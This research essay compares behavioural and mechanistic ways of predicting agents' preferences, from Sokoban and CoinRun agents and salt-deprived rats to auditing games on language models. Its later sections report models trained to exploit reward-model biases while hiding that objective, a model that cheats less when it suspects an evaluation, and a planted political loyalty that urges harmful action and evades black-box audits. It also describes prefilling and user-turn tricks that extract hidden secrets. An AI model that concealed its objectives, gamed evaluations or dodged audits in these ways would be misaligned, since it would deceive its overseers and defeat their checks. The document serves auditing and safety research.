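The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out sequences of moves in a world model, a learned imitation of the game, before each move. A third agent, DRC, has no separate planning component but behaves somewhat as if it plans. For example, it plays better when it has more time to compute. The fourth agent, IMPALA, does not plan.

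For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. They also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves.

Given only the current position and MuZero's current move, the predictor got all five later moves right 40% of the time. Adding the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most raised this to 87%. MuZero may still depart from that sequence, because it searches again before every move. The activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of their moves but did not improve predictions about the blue square. The square had no effect on the reward, so these agents may not have represented it.

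MuZero's plan is easier to use partly because its designers built the component that makes plans, so they know what its output means. In Armstrong's terms, this is structured white-box knowledge, whereas the activations of DRC and IMPALA are numbers that aren't labeled with what they represent.

Simulation gave even better predictions than reading plans when the world model was accurate. That comparison is between different agents as well as different methods, because Chung and colleagues simulated only DRC and IMPALA and read plans only in MuZero and Thinker. But simulation also gave better predictions than reading the activations of DRC and IMPALA.

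The researchers then made it hard to learn an accurate world model. They shrank the model, cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or displayed the player up to one step from its true position. Predictions of moves generally lost less accuracy when they came from a plan than from a simulation, but neither method was consistently better for the blue square. In one sequence from the shrunken model, the player pushed a box through a wall. An agent that sees such impossible positions may do things it would never do in the real game. Planning can often work with a rougher model because it mainly requires predicting which moves lead to good results.

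### One training record, two goals

A simulation also has to include the conditions that the agent will meet. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known early example of what happens otherwise. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, an agent would often miss it and carry on to the end of the level.

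In the training levels, an agent that wants the coin makes the same moves as an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end. Observing more play on those levels would not have helped us distinguish them, just as watching someone choose repeatedly between two tubs can't help us distinguish a taste for chocolate from a habit of going left if the chocolate is always on the left.

An agent is more likely to pursue the coin if its training levels are more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent found coins anywhere in a level. The learning algorithm also affects which goal the agent pursues. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different algorithm went for the coin in new levels, even though it had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. It kept learning in the new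 levels but received no information about rewards there.

When experimenters can create a new condition, they rarely need to examine the agent's internals to find out what it will do there. To predict an agent's goal, for example, it is far easier to move the coin in one test level than to look inside the agent for a signal that tracks the coin, as Mini and colleagues did for the cheese, and check whether that signal affects the moves. Knowledge of the mechanism is more valuable when the condition is too dangerous, too expensive or too far in the future to try.

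### How far does past behaviour constrain new choices?

If nobody can try the new condition, past behaviour may still rule some choices out. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt calculate when it does, using several strong assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a model of cause and effect in its world, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
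- Its beliefs about what each action leads to in the familiar environment are correct. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The researcher has seen how every action turns out there, including the utility it brings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agent then learns that one feature of the environment will change. An action is *provably suboptimal* if some other action does better under every model that fits the observations. A researcher can rule that action out without knowing which of these models the agent has. If the action is the dangerous one, ruling it out may be enough for safety.

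For example, suppose the agent buys a scoop every day from a shop whose freezer is properly cold on 90% of days. On those days, the agent enjoys chocolate 80% of the time and vanilla 30% of the time, and its utility is 1 for a scoop it enjoys and 0 for one it doesn't. The shop now installs a freezer that is always cold.

The agent doesn't necessarily expect to enjoy chocolate 80% of the time and vanilla 30% of the time from now on. The old freezer may have failed mainly in hot weather, and the agent may believe that properly frozen vanilla is wonderful on a hot day. If the freezer always failed on hot days, nobody has ever observed properly frozen vanilla on a hot day, so the data can't contradict the belief.

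The researcher therefore has to compare the worst case for chocolate with the best case for vanilla. In the worst case, the agent expects never to enjoy chocolate on the days when the old freezer would have failed, so chocolate's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the best case, the agent expects always to enjoy vanilla on those days, so vanilla's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37. Chocolate's expected utility is still higher by 0.35, so vanilla is provably suboptimal.

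If the old freezer had been cold on only 40% of days, the worst case for chocolate would be 0.32 and the best case for vanilla 0.72. The agent might then choose either. In general, let p be how often the new condition already occurred in the old environment, and let a and b be the average utilities of actions A and B when it did. Then

advantage of A over B ≥ p·a − (p·b + 1 − p).

If the right-hand side is above zero, the agent won't choose B. With the ice-cream figures, this requires p to be more than two-thirds. The full theorem also covers agents that observe something, such as the weather, before they choose.

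No other analysis of the same data could rule out more actions, because whenever the theorem fails to rule out an action, two models fit everything observed, and different actions are best under each. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI choosing between two treatments for patients about to start a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model that fits all the earlier data, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under another that also fits, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%.

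Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range, and so does knowing what causes what. If the researcher knew that nothing influenced both the freezer and the agent's enjoyment, chocolate's advantage would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

With less knowledge, the range of possible behaviour is wider. If the agent learns that something about the freezer will change but not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Past behaviour also rules out nothing if the utility the researcher measures might be unrelated to what the agent wants, as when a researcher counts coins and the agent wants to reach the end of the level. A researcher who could read the agent's model directly wouldn't need to consider the extremes of this range, and could look up what the agent believes about vanilla on hot days.

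### Salt water and a change of state

The new freezer changes the agent's surroundings, whereas Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the animal and kept its surroundings the same.

Researchers trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever, accompanied by a sound, always signaled that a tube was about to squirt water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third lever signaled nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rat did. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall when it appeared.

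After at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimic the signals of a severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it within seconds, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt water since the injections. They showed no extra interest in the sugar lever and continued to ignore the lever that predicted neither liquid.

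All of the rats' past behaviour pointed to avoidance. In a standard learning model, a rat stores a value V for the lever and updates it after each encounter:

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is how good the outcome was, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If a squirt of salt water counts as −1, V is close to −1 after 50 encounters. The injections don't change V. Seeing the lever without salt water, which makes r equal to 0, can raise V towards 0 but never above it. On this model, the lever could become attractive only after the rat had tasted the salt water in its new state and found it good.

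A researcher who knows two facts about the mechanism would make the opposite prediction. Salt shortage makes intense saltiness pleasant to a rat, and the rat remembers that the lever leads to a salty taste, not just to something bad. In the terms used for the fly experiments, the rat has stored the taste's identity, and its brain recalculates the valence based on its current needs.

Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which appeared four years before their experiment. Leaving aside rewards further in the future, the lever's current pull is roughly

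V + log κ,

where κ represents the effect of the rat's current state. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever is as repellent as the rat has learned it to be. If V is −1 and salt shortage raises log κ to 3, the pull becomes +2. The formula doesn't predict how large κ will be. Applied equally to all three levers, it would also make all of them more attractive. The prediction that only the salt lever changes depends on the rat's memory of what each lever leads to.

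Two later tests support this explanation. When the rats tasted the salt water that same day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out their tongues, as on any earlier day. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them less, although they had not tasted the strong salt water again.

Extrapolation fails when the record covers only rats with enough salt, but black-box analysis might still have predicted the change from a broader record. A rat's full policy includes what it does when short of salt, and a researcher could learn that part by watching other rats. In earlier experiments, rats short of salt drank a sour or bitter liquid that they had previously tasted mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any.

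Predicting behaviour from a mechanism also requires knowing the mechanism in detail. In some other experiments, rats had learned to do something to get salt. When they became short of salt, they did it more only after tasting the salt again. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue such as the lever can trigger an immediate change, while a rat that decides by remembering how good an outcome was must first taste it again. Someone who knew only that rats short of salt like salt would have correctly predicted the behaviour at the lever but been wrong about the other experiments.

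### Altering the mechanism itself

A drug, an injury or an edit to a network's weights can produce an agent that nobody has observed. Past choices are little help in predicting what such an agent will do, so we have to know which parts of the agent the behaviour depends on. Some predictions of this kind succeed. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, an appetite for salt depends on both the taste of salt and a signal that the body needs it, and disrupting either impairs the appetite.

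Other predictions fail. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge looked for a protein that neurons make after being active. In rats short of salt that had seen the salt lever, this protein had increased most in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Neuroscientists often regard dopamine in this region as driving motivation, so blocking the dopamine receptors there should reduce an animal's appetite for salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking them had no effect, although switching off the region did reduce the motivation for salt.

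Similarly, nobody could have inferred from the success of steering in Gemma that deleting the preference vector would barely change its choices.

### When the agent suspects a test

Predictions from test results assume that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. The ice-cream agent that picks whatever the observer wants violates this assumption, and some AI models may too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

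That figure alone doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did find a change in Fable 5.2, a version of the same model. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if a model cheats less whenever it suspects a test, a low rate of cheating in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

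Experimenters can tell a model that it is in a test, but they can't easily convince it that it isn't. Interpretability tools offer another way to check whether awareness of a test affects its behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator use such tools to examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and a judge then scored whether test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of the transcripts. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct predictions of the model's behaviour for the effect of test awareness.

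| Question | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent choose in conditions like those on record? | Extrapolating its choices | Every mechanism that fits the record predicts much the same choices |
| What will people choose when there are no choices to go on? | Brain activity, interpreted using other choices | It gives some information, though accuracy may be low |
| What will a program do in its next few moves? | Simulation if the simulated world is accurate, otherwise its plan if it has a readable one | An agent may behave oddly in a faulty simulation |
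| Which of two goals that coincided in training will it pursue? | A behavioural test that separates them | One level with the coin moved can be enough |
| What will it do in a new condition that nobody can test? | Its internal model if researchers can read it, otherwise bounds from behaviour | Behaviour rules out an option only under strong assumptions, and usually only if the condition was already common |
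| What will it want when its bodily needs change? | Knowledge of the mechanism, or records of similar agents in that state | Its own record covers only the old state |
| What will it do after someone removes or edits a part? | Knowledge of the mechanism, then a test of the altered agent | Other parts may take over |
| Will it behave the same way outside a test? | Both methods together | Its behaviour may depend on whether it suspects a test, and internal signals may reveal the suspicion |

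## How do the two methods compare when the hidden preference is known in advance?

Investigators can't check their conclusions about an ordinary model's preferences, because nobody knows the right answers. To avoid this problem, researchers train a preference into a model, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. They call the altered model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, and the exercise an auditing game. Since the researchers know the answer, they can check each guess, compare different tools on the same model, and look for false alarms by running the tools on an unaltered copy.

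### A model that puts chocolate in recipes

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people want. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs in the dish, and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor.

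*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The model first learned about the biases from invented documents, some of which cited a fictitious Oxford study. The researchers then trained it to exploit the biases, partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned.

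The model with the planted preference resembles the ice-cream agent that picks whatever it thinks the observer wants. The model prefers high scores, and it adds chocolate to its recipes, including one for hummus, to get them. Someone who saw only the recipes would conclude that it likes chocolate.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned one preference rather than 52 separate habits. The researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but never practised exploiting them, and it still exploited them. In the replication, the result depended on the training method. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B exploited the omitted biases after training on pairs of better and worse answers. When it was trained only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited them less than before, possibly because of a flaw in how the researchers filtered the examples.

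The experimenters know exactly what they trained the model on, but they still have to infer how it generalised, so even here the preference is not quite settled. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who took part in the game, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a test in which the model read an invented report that AIs love giving financial advice. It then sometimes gave financial advice when asked about volcanoes. Bricken thinks the model does whatever AI models are found to do, which isn't the same as wanting high scores. Another test supports the view that it wants high scores. The researchers described a new bias to the model and attributed it either to a reward model or to somebody else, such as a mathematician. During training, the model's tendency to favour the reward model's bias over the other one grew by 11 percentage points. The replication found only a small difference.

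### Four teams look for the objective

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and read the replies. VentureBeat reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Bricken told Patel that the teams had three days and one of the two interpretability teams finished in 90 minutes.

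Much of the internal evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a layer's activations as a short list of active "features" that may each correspond to a recognisable idea. In Bricken's account, a feature for reward-model bias was among the most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, before the model had written anything. This is a strong clue because it points to the common cause rather than only to one symptom, such as chocolate.

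Another clue came from the model's text, because the researchers had trained it to keep the secret when it wrote as the assistant but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that in the original experiment, having the model write as the user revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%.

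The winning teams had training data as well as weights, so the game is weaker evidence for white-box analysis than it is often taken to be. The data included documents that described the biases in plain English, so a team could find the answer by searching for the right words. Only one team was in the API condition, so it is also hard to tell whether it failed because of bad luck, lack of skill or lack of access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a game about models that deliberately underperform, makes a similar point about its own single team of investigators. People who have learned the answer can't play again, so nobody can estimate a success rate.

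AI investigators can play the same game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools won in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate how well it would do in other games.

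The replication gives a cleaner comparison because its researchers tested prompts and internals on the same model. After the model was trained to conceal its biases, having it write the user's turn and having it continue a third-person description both failed almost completely to reveal them. A sparse autoencoder did find one feature that was active where the model quoted needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and on the documents about the biases. But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an investigator who didn't know the biases might have dismissed it. The researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped an auditing team.

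### Fifty-six models, thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more widely in *AuditBench* by training 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each. Some behaviours are preferences, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others are closer to habits, such as getting more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Half the models learned their behaviour from invented documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. All the models were then trained not to admit to their behaviour, half of them with a more effective method that also penalised admissions.

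The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
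| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The model continues replies whose first words the tool has written | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and in each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all.

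White-box tools helped only with the easiest models. When a model had learned from documents and had the milder training in concealment, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When it had learned from demonstrations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger training in concealment, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

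The black-box tools had a similar weakness. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, but averaged only about 31% on the rest. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can write more of them when it continues raw text, so the investigator can read a description of the preference instead of inferring it from choices. On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training in concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

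White-box tools helped in some cases and not in others. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. White-box tools didn't help the agent find it. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Another model had a bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in only one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders raised this to eight by revealing features related to regulation, which the agent used to decide what to ask about. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools reached 15.

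These scores depend on the investigator as well as the tool. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made the investigation worse, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence.

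The scoring is also generous, since nobody investigating an ordinary model could tell which of ten guesses was right. *Pando* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which models learn to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts and the investigator has to predict their decisions in new cases. An investigator of the ice-cream agent would have to learn, for instance, that it takes chocolate only when the shop is busy and the price is low. The test is also designed to stop investigators from reading the rule off the model's replies, so that any gain from a white-box tool comes from the model's internals.

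### Secrets that a model denies knowing

Prompting also did best in a study of hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models to give advice suited to a woman or to a man while denying that they knew the user's gender. They trained a second set to follow coded instructions without revealing them, and a third to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. These secrets are beliefs and instructions, not preferences, but an investigator has to find them too to explain an agent's choices.

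The models usually refused to answer or denied knowing the secret when the investigators asked about it directly. But they often revealed it truthfully when the investigators began the reply for them, with words such as "My secret is:". This technique and a similar one using the user's side of the conversation led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools also did better than reading the replies alone, but by a smaller margin. For the secret word, all the methods were largely ineffective when the investigators asked direct questions.

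Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse a question without using the secret, so the secret may be missing from its activations then. White-box tools worked better on ordinary requests where the model needed the secret to answer. If the same is true of preferences, a researcher should record an agent's activations while it chooses between chocolate and vanilla, not while it declines to discuss its preferences.

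### A preference that rarely shows

All these black-box successes depend on finding an input that brings out the hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made such an input much harder to find. They trained three sizes of the Qwen model to favour one politician, but only when talking to users with extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. In those conversations, the models encouraged harmful action about 70% of the time. They almost never did so when the user had no such views or when the views favoured another politician.

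Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling. When the investigators didn't know whom the model favoured, none of the 1,350 replies from the three models revealed the loyalty, even when the questions used the condition that triggers it. Direct questions worked 10–17% of the time when the investigators knew the politician's name. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also failed to distinguish the trained models from ordinary ones unless it was told almost everything.

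Telling the auditor, Petri, both the politician and the condition created the opposite problem. Petri elicited behaviour that looked loyal in 40% of audits of the smallest trained model, but also in 70% of audits of the same model without the training. An investigator who hadn't audited the untrained model would have taken the 40% as confirmation of the loyalty.

The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning random samples of 100 training conversations were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although more of its warnings were false at that level. The study didn't test white-box tools, so it doesn't show whether the activations would have revealed the loyalty.

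Two newer methods need white-box access because they change the model's weights, but the evidence they produce is text. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. This could help with narrow loyalties, but nobody has yet compared it with other methods. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a way to train models to describe what they have learned to do, which outperformed all the black-box and white-box tools on AuditBench.

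### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, and that the investigator's choice of queries biases the result. An investigator with the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would push the model towards a suspected behaviour. They can also fine-tune the model and examine its representations. The paper treats access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

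The best example is a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only show that it didn't in the cases tested. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the difference. Similarly, an agent that has no representation of which flavour the observer likes can't be choosing chocolate to please the observer. But it is difficult to establish that the representation is absent, since a classifier may fail because it is too simple.

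The strongest reply is that the agent in AuditBench found more with prompts even when it had white-box tools. It could use several of the methods that Casper and colleagues recommend, but none did as well as the three best black-box tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice. If a feature seems to mean "likes chocolate", somebody still has to test that interpretation by checking what the model chooses.

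This reply is convincing about interpretability tools as they stood in early 2026, but much less so about access. The best black-box tools in AuditBench needed control over the model's raw input text, so that the model would continue a document or write the user's message. Cywiński and colleagues class this as black-box but note that it goes beyond standard API access. An outsider with an ordinary chat window would have had the 35.5% success rate. The method that has since done best on AuditBench requires changing the weights, and the narrow loyalty was discovered through the training data. Casper and colleagues were therefore probably right that investigators need more than queries, although reading activations has so far contributed less than their argument suggests.

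### Do planted preferences resemble learned ones?

A planted preference usually comes from brief training on one subject, which can make it unusually easy for white-box methods to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training alters a small, readable part of a model's representations. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word, because training on little else had made the word prominent throughout the activations. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data removed much of the advantage. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how researchers train it.

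Black-box tools can also benefit from the artificial way these preferences were trained. Text completion succeeded on models that learned their preferences from thousands of documents describing those preferences. Few models learn this way, so the success may not carry over. But most of these models were also trained to conceal their preferences, which could make them harder to find than natural ones. Gemma's natural preference for helpful tasks, for example, is obvious from its choices.

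Planted preferences may also have a different internal form from those a model acquires in its main training. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the probe for the ordinary Assistant's preferences no longer predicted the model's choices. A tool that finds one kind of preference might therefore miss the other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that are useful on planted behaviours are also useful on natural ones.

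Some planted objectives resemble those that models learn in ordinary training. Models learn to exploit flaws in reward models, for example, and flattering users is a familiar result. Investigators have also used tools from auditing games on models with nothing planted in them. One agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. From conversations alone, it also found a natural tendency in Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Without a full list of the model's tendencies, though, nobody can say how many others it missed.

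## Is a preference the choices themselves or the state that produces them?

An auditing game can leave a model's preferences unclear, as it did with the model that put chocolate in recipes. More data can settle a disagreement about those preferences only if both sides mean the same thing by "preference".

Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern of choices. Mentalists hold that it is a mental state that, together with the agent's beliefs, causes choices. Interpretivists hold that it is a real pattern that we find by making sense of the agent as a whole, and that no separate part of the agent has to correspond to it.

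### Behaviourism: a preference is consistent choice

Samuelson's proposal to define preferences as choices found a bold modern defence in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer first circulated in 2005. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economics is about choices, such as what people buy at which prices.
2. A claim about a person's mind or brain either changes what a theory predicts people will choose, or it doesn't.
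3. If it does, economists can test the theory on choices alone. If it doesn't, the claim adds nothing to economics.
4. So, for economics, a preference is whatever the choices reveal, and no brain scan can overrule them.

Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that Gul and Pesendorfer only have to keep mental states out of economic science, and can still accept that people have minds.

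Milton Friedman gave a more modest reason to ignore the mechanism. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles, so we can predict his shots with formulas he has never learned. Similarly, economists can predict a shopper's choices with a utility function that the shopper never calculates. *How can neuroscience inform economics* (2004) accepts that this "as if" approach made sense while the brain remained largely a black box. But the billiards player does have some mechanism for aiming, so Friedman's argument only justifies using utility functions for prediction and doesn't show that a preference is nothing more than choices.

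The economist Noah Smith (2015), in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, attacks step 3 with an example from finance. Share prices vary more than simple theories predict, either because investors' appetite for risk changes or because their expectations are irrational. A standard equation for the price p of a share is

p = E[mx],

where E stands for the expected value, m reflects investors' preferences and x reflects their beliefs about what the share will pay. Prices alone can't show whether m or x has moved. A survey of investors' expectations might, and if its results also predicted the next change in prices, a trader could make money from it.

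Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the survey matters only because it predicts new choices, which step 3 allows. That seems fair, but brain data could be useful in the same way. Smith's doubts were practical, since as of 2015 he couldn't think of much that neuroscience had contributed to economics.

Other critics think the border around economics is artificial. *How mindless is standard economics really?* (Schipper, 2009) argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure. Econlib (2006) accepts that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

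### Mentalism: a preference is a state that causes choice

In an example from Dietrich and List, Franz walks to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office doesn't. Most economic models have this form. They give an agent preferences and beliefs, and derive the action from both. Dietrich and List argue from three premises that such preferences are real:

1. The best theories of economic decisions are committed to preferences and beliefs, meaning that the theories couldn't be true unless something played those roles.
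2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that whatever their best theories are committed to exists, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Palaeobiologists, for example, have only fossils and rocks to study, but their theories are about how life evolved. Physicists also had a theory that posited the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one.

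A follower of Friedman would reject the second premise and treat utility as a calculating device. The first premise is also less certain than it looks. Dietrich and List themselves accept that theories in which people follow simple rules of thumb are serious rivals to those in which people maximise something. If such rules explained choices best, economics might need preferences less.

The argument also doesn't imply that a preference is a number stored in some group of cells. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by what they do. Beliefs represent the world, and preferences motivate action. Dietrich and List also oppose attempts to replace talk of minds with talk of brains. The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that preferences are real but rejects the comparison with particles, because he thinks people's desires are as much a part of everyday reality as tables and chairs.

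Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest illustrates the case for mentalism. At home, the guest picks the largest apple. At a party, he takes the medium apple from a bowl holding a large, a medium and a small one. If the large one is gone, he takes the small one. He therefore picks medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other, so no ranking of the apples alone can explain his choices. He might choose this way because he dislikes taking the biggest apple available, follows a rule of manners or wants his host's approval.

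All three explanations fit what the guest did at the party, but Dietrich and List argue that only some of them may fit what he would tell us or do elsewhere. A behaviourist can accept the point about what he would do elsewhere, and test it by watching him eat alone. So the example refutes a crude behaviourism that describes options only by their size, but not one that also takes the guest's surroundings into account.

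### Interpretivism: a preference is a real pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs and other mental states to centres of gravity. Nobody could find an object's centre of gravity by cutting the object open, but knowing where it is helps us predict when the object will topple. Usefulness matters because we can define pointless abstractions just as precisely. Dennett's example of a pointless one is the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost.

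Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether we can describe the data more briefly than by listing them. If an agent chooses between chocolate and vanilla 1,000 times, listing the choices takes 1,000 bits. If it took chocolate 990 times, we can write "chocolate, except on these ten occasions". Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits, so the description needs only a little over 100. If it took chocolate 730 times, the most efficient code needs about 840 bits, which is still less than 1,000, so the pattern is noisier but real.

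The argument for preferences as patterns then has three steps:

1. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list.
2. Describing people in terms of what they believe and want predicts their behaviour with far less information than a physical description would. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck without tracing a single nerve signal.
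3. Such a pattern doesn't need a matching structure inside the agent. A bird's wings follow the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird doesn't represent those principles anywhere.

Dennett rejects the objection that a mere pattern can't cause anything. He counts a difference as a cause if it reliably changes what happens next. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd much better than the colour of its letters does.

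A more serious problem is that brevity alone can't distinguish a preference from its opposite, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the maximiser and the minimiser have about equally short descriptions. Dennett can exclude the minimiser only because his method, the "intentional stance", assumes that the agent is rational. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), he adds that the method's success is a practical matter, whether or not the object "really" has beliefs. Rationality is a reasonable assumption for most people, but it is still an assumption about the planner.

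Dennett also accepts that two interpretations may be equally good. Suppose Brown thinks Ella loves chocolate and sometimes buys vanilla by accident, while Jones thinks she likes variety and sometimes forgets what she bought last. Each predicts correctly on some days when the other is wrong, and over the years they do equally well. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them is right. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compares rival interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, two scales that give different numbers for the same temperature.

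### Three hard cases

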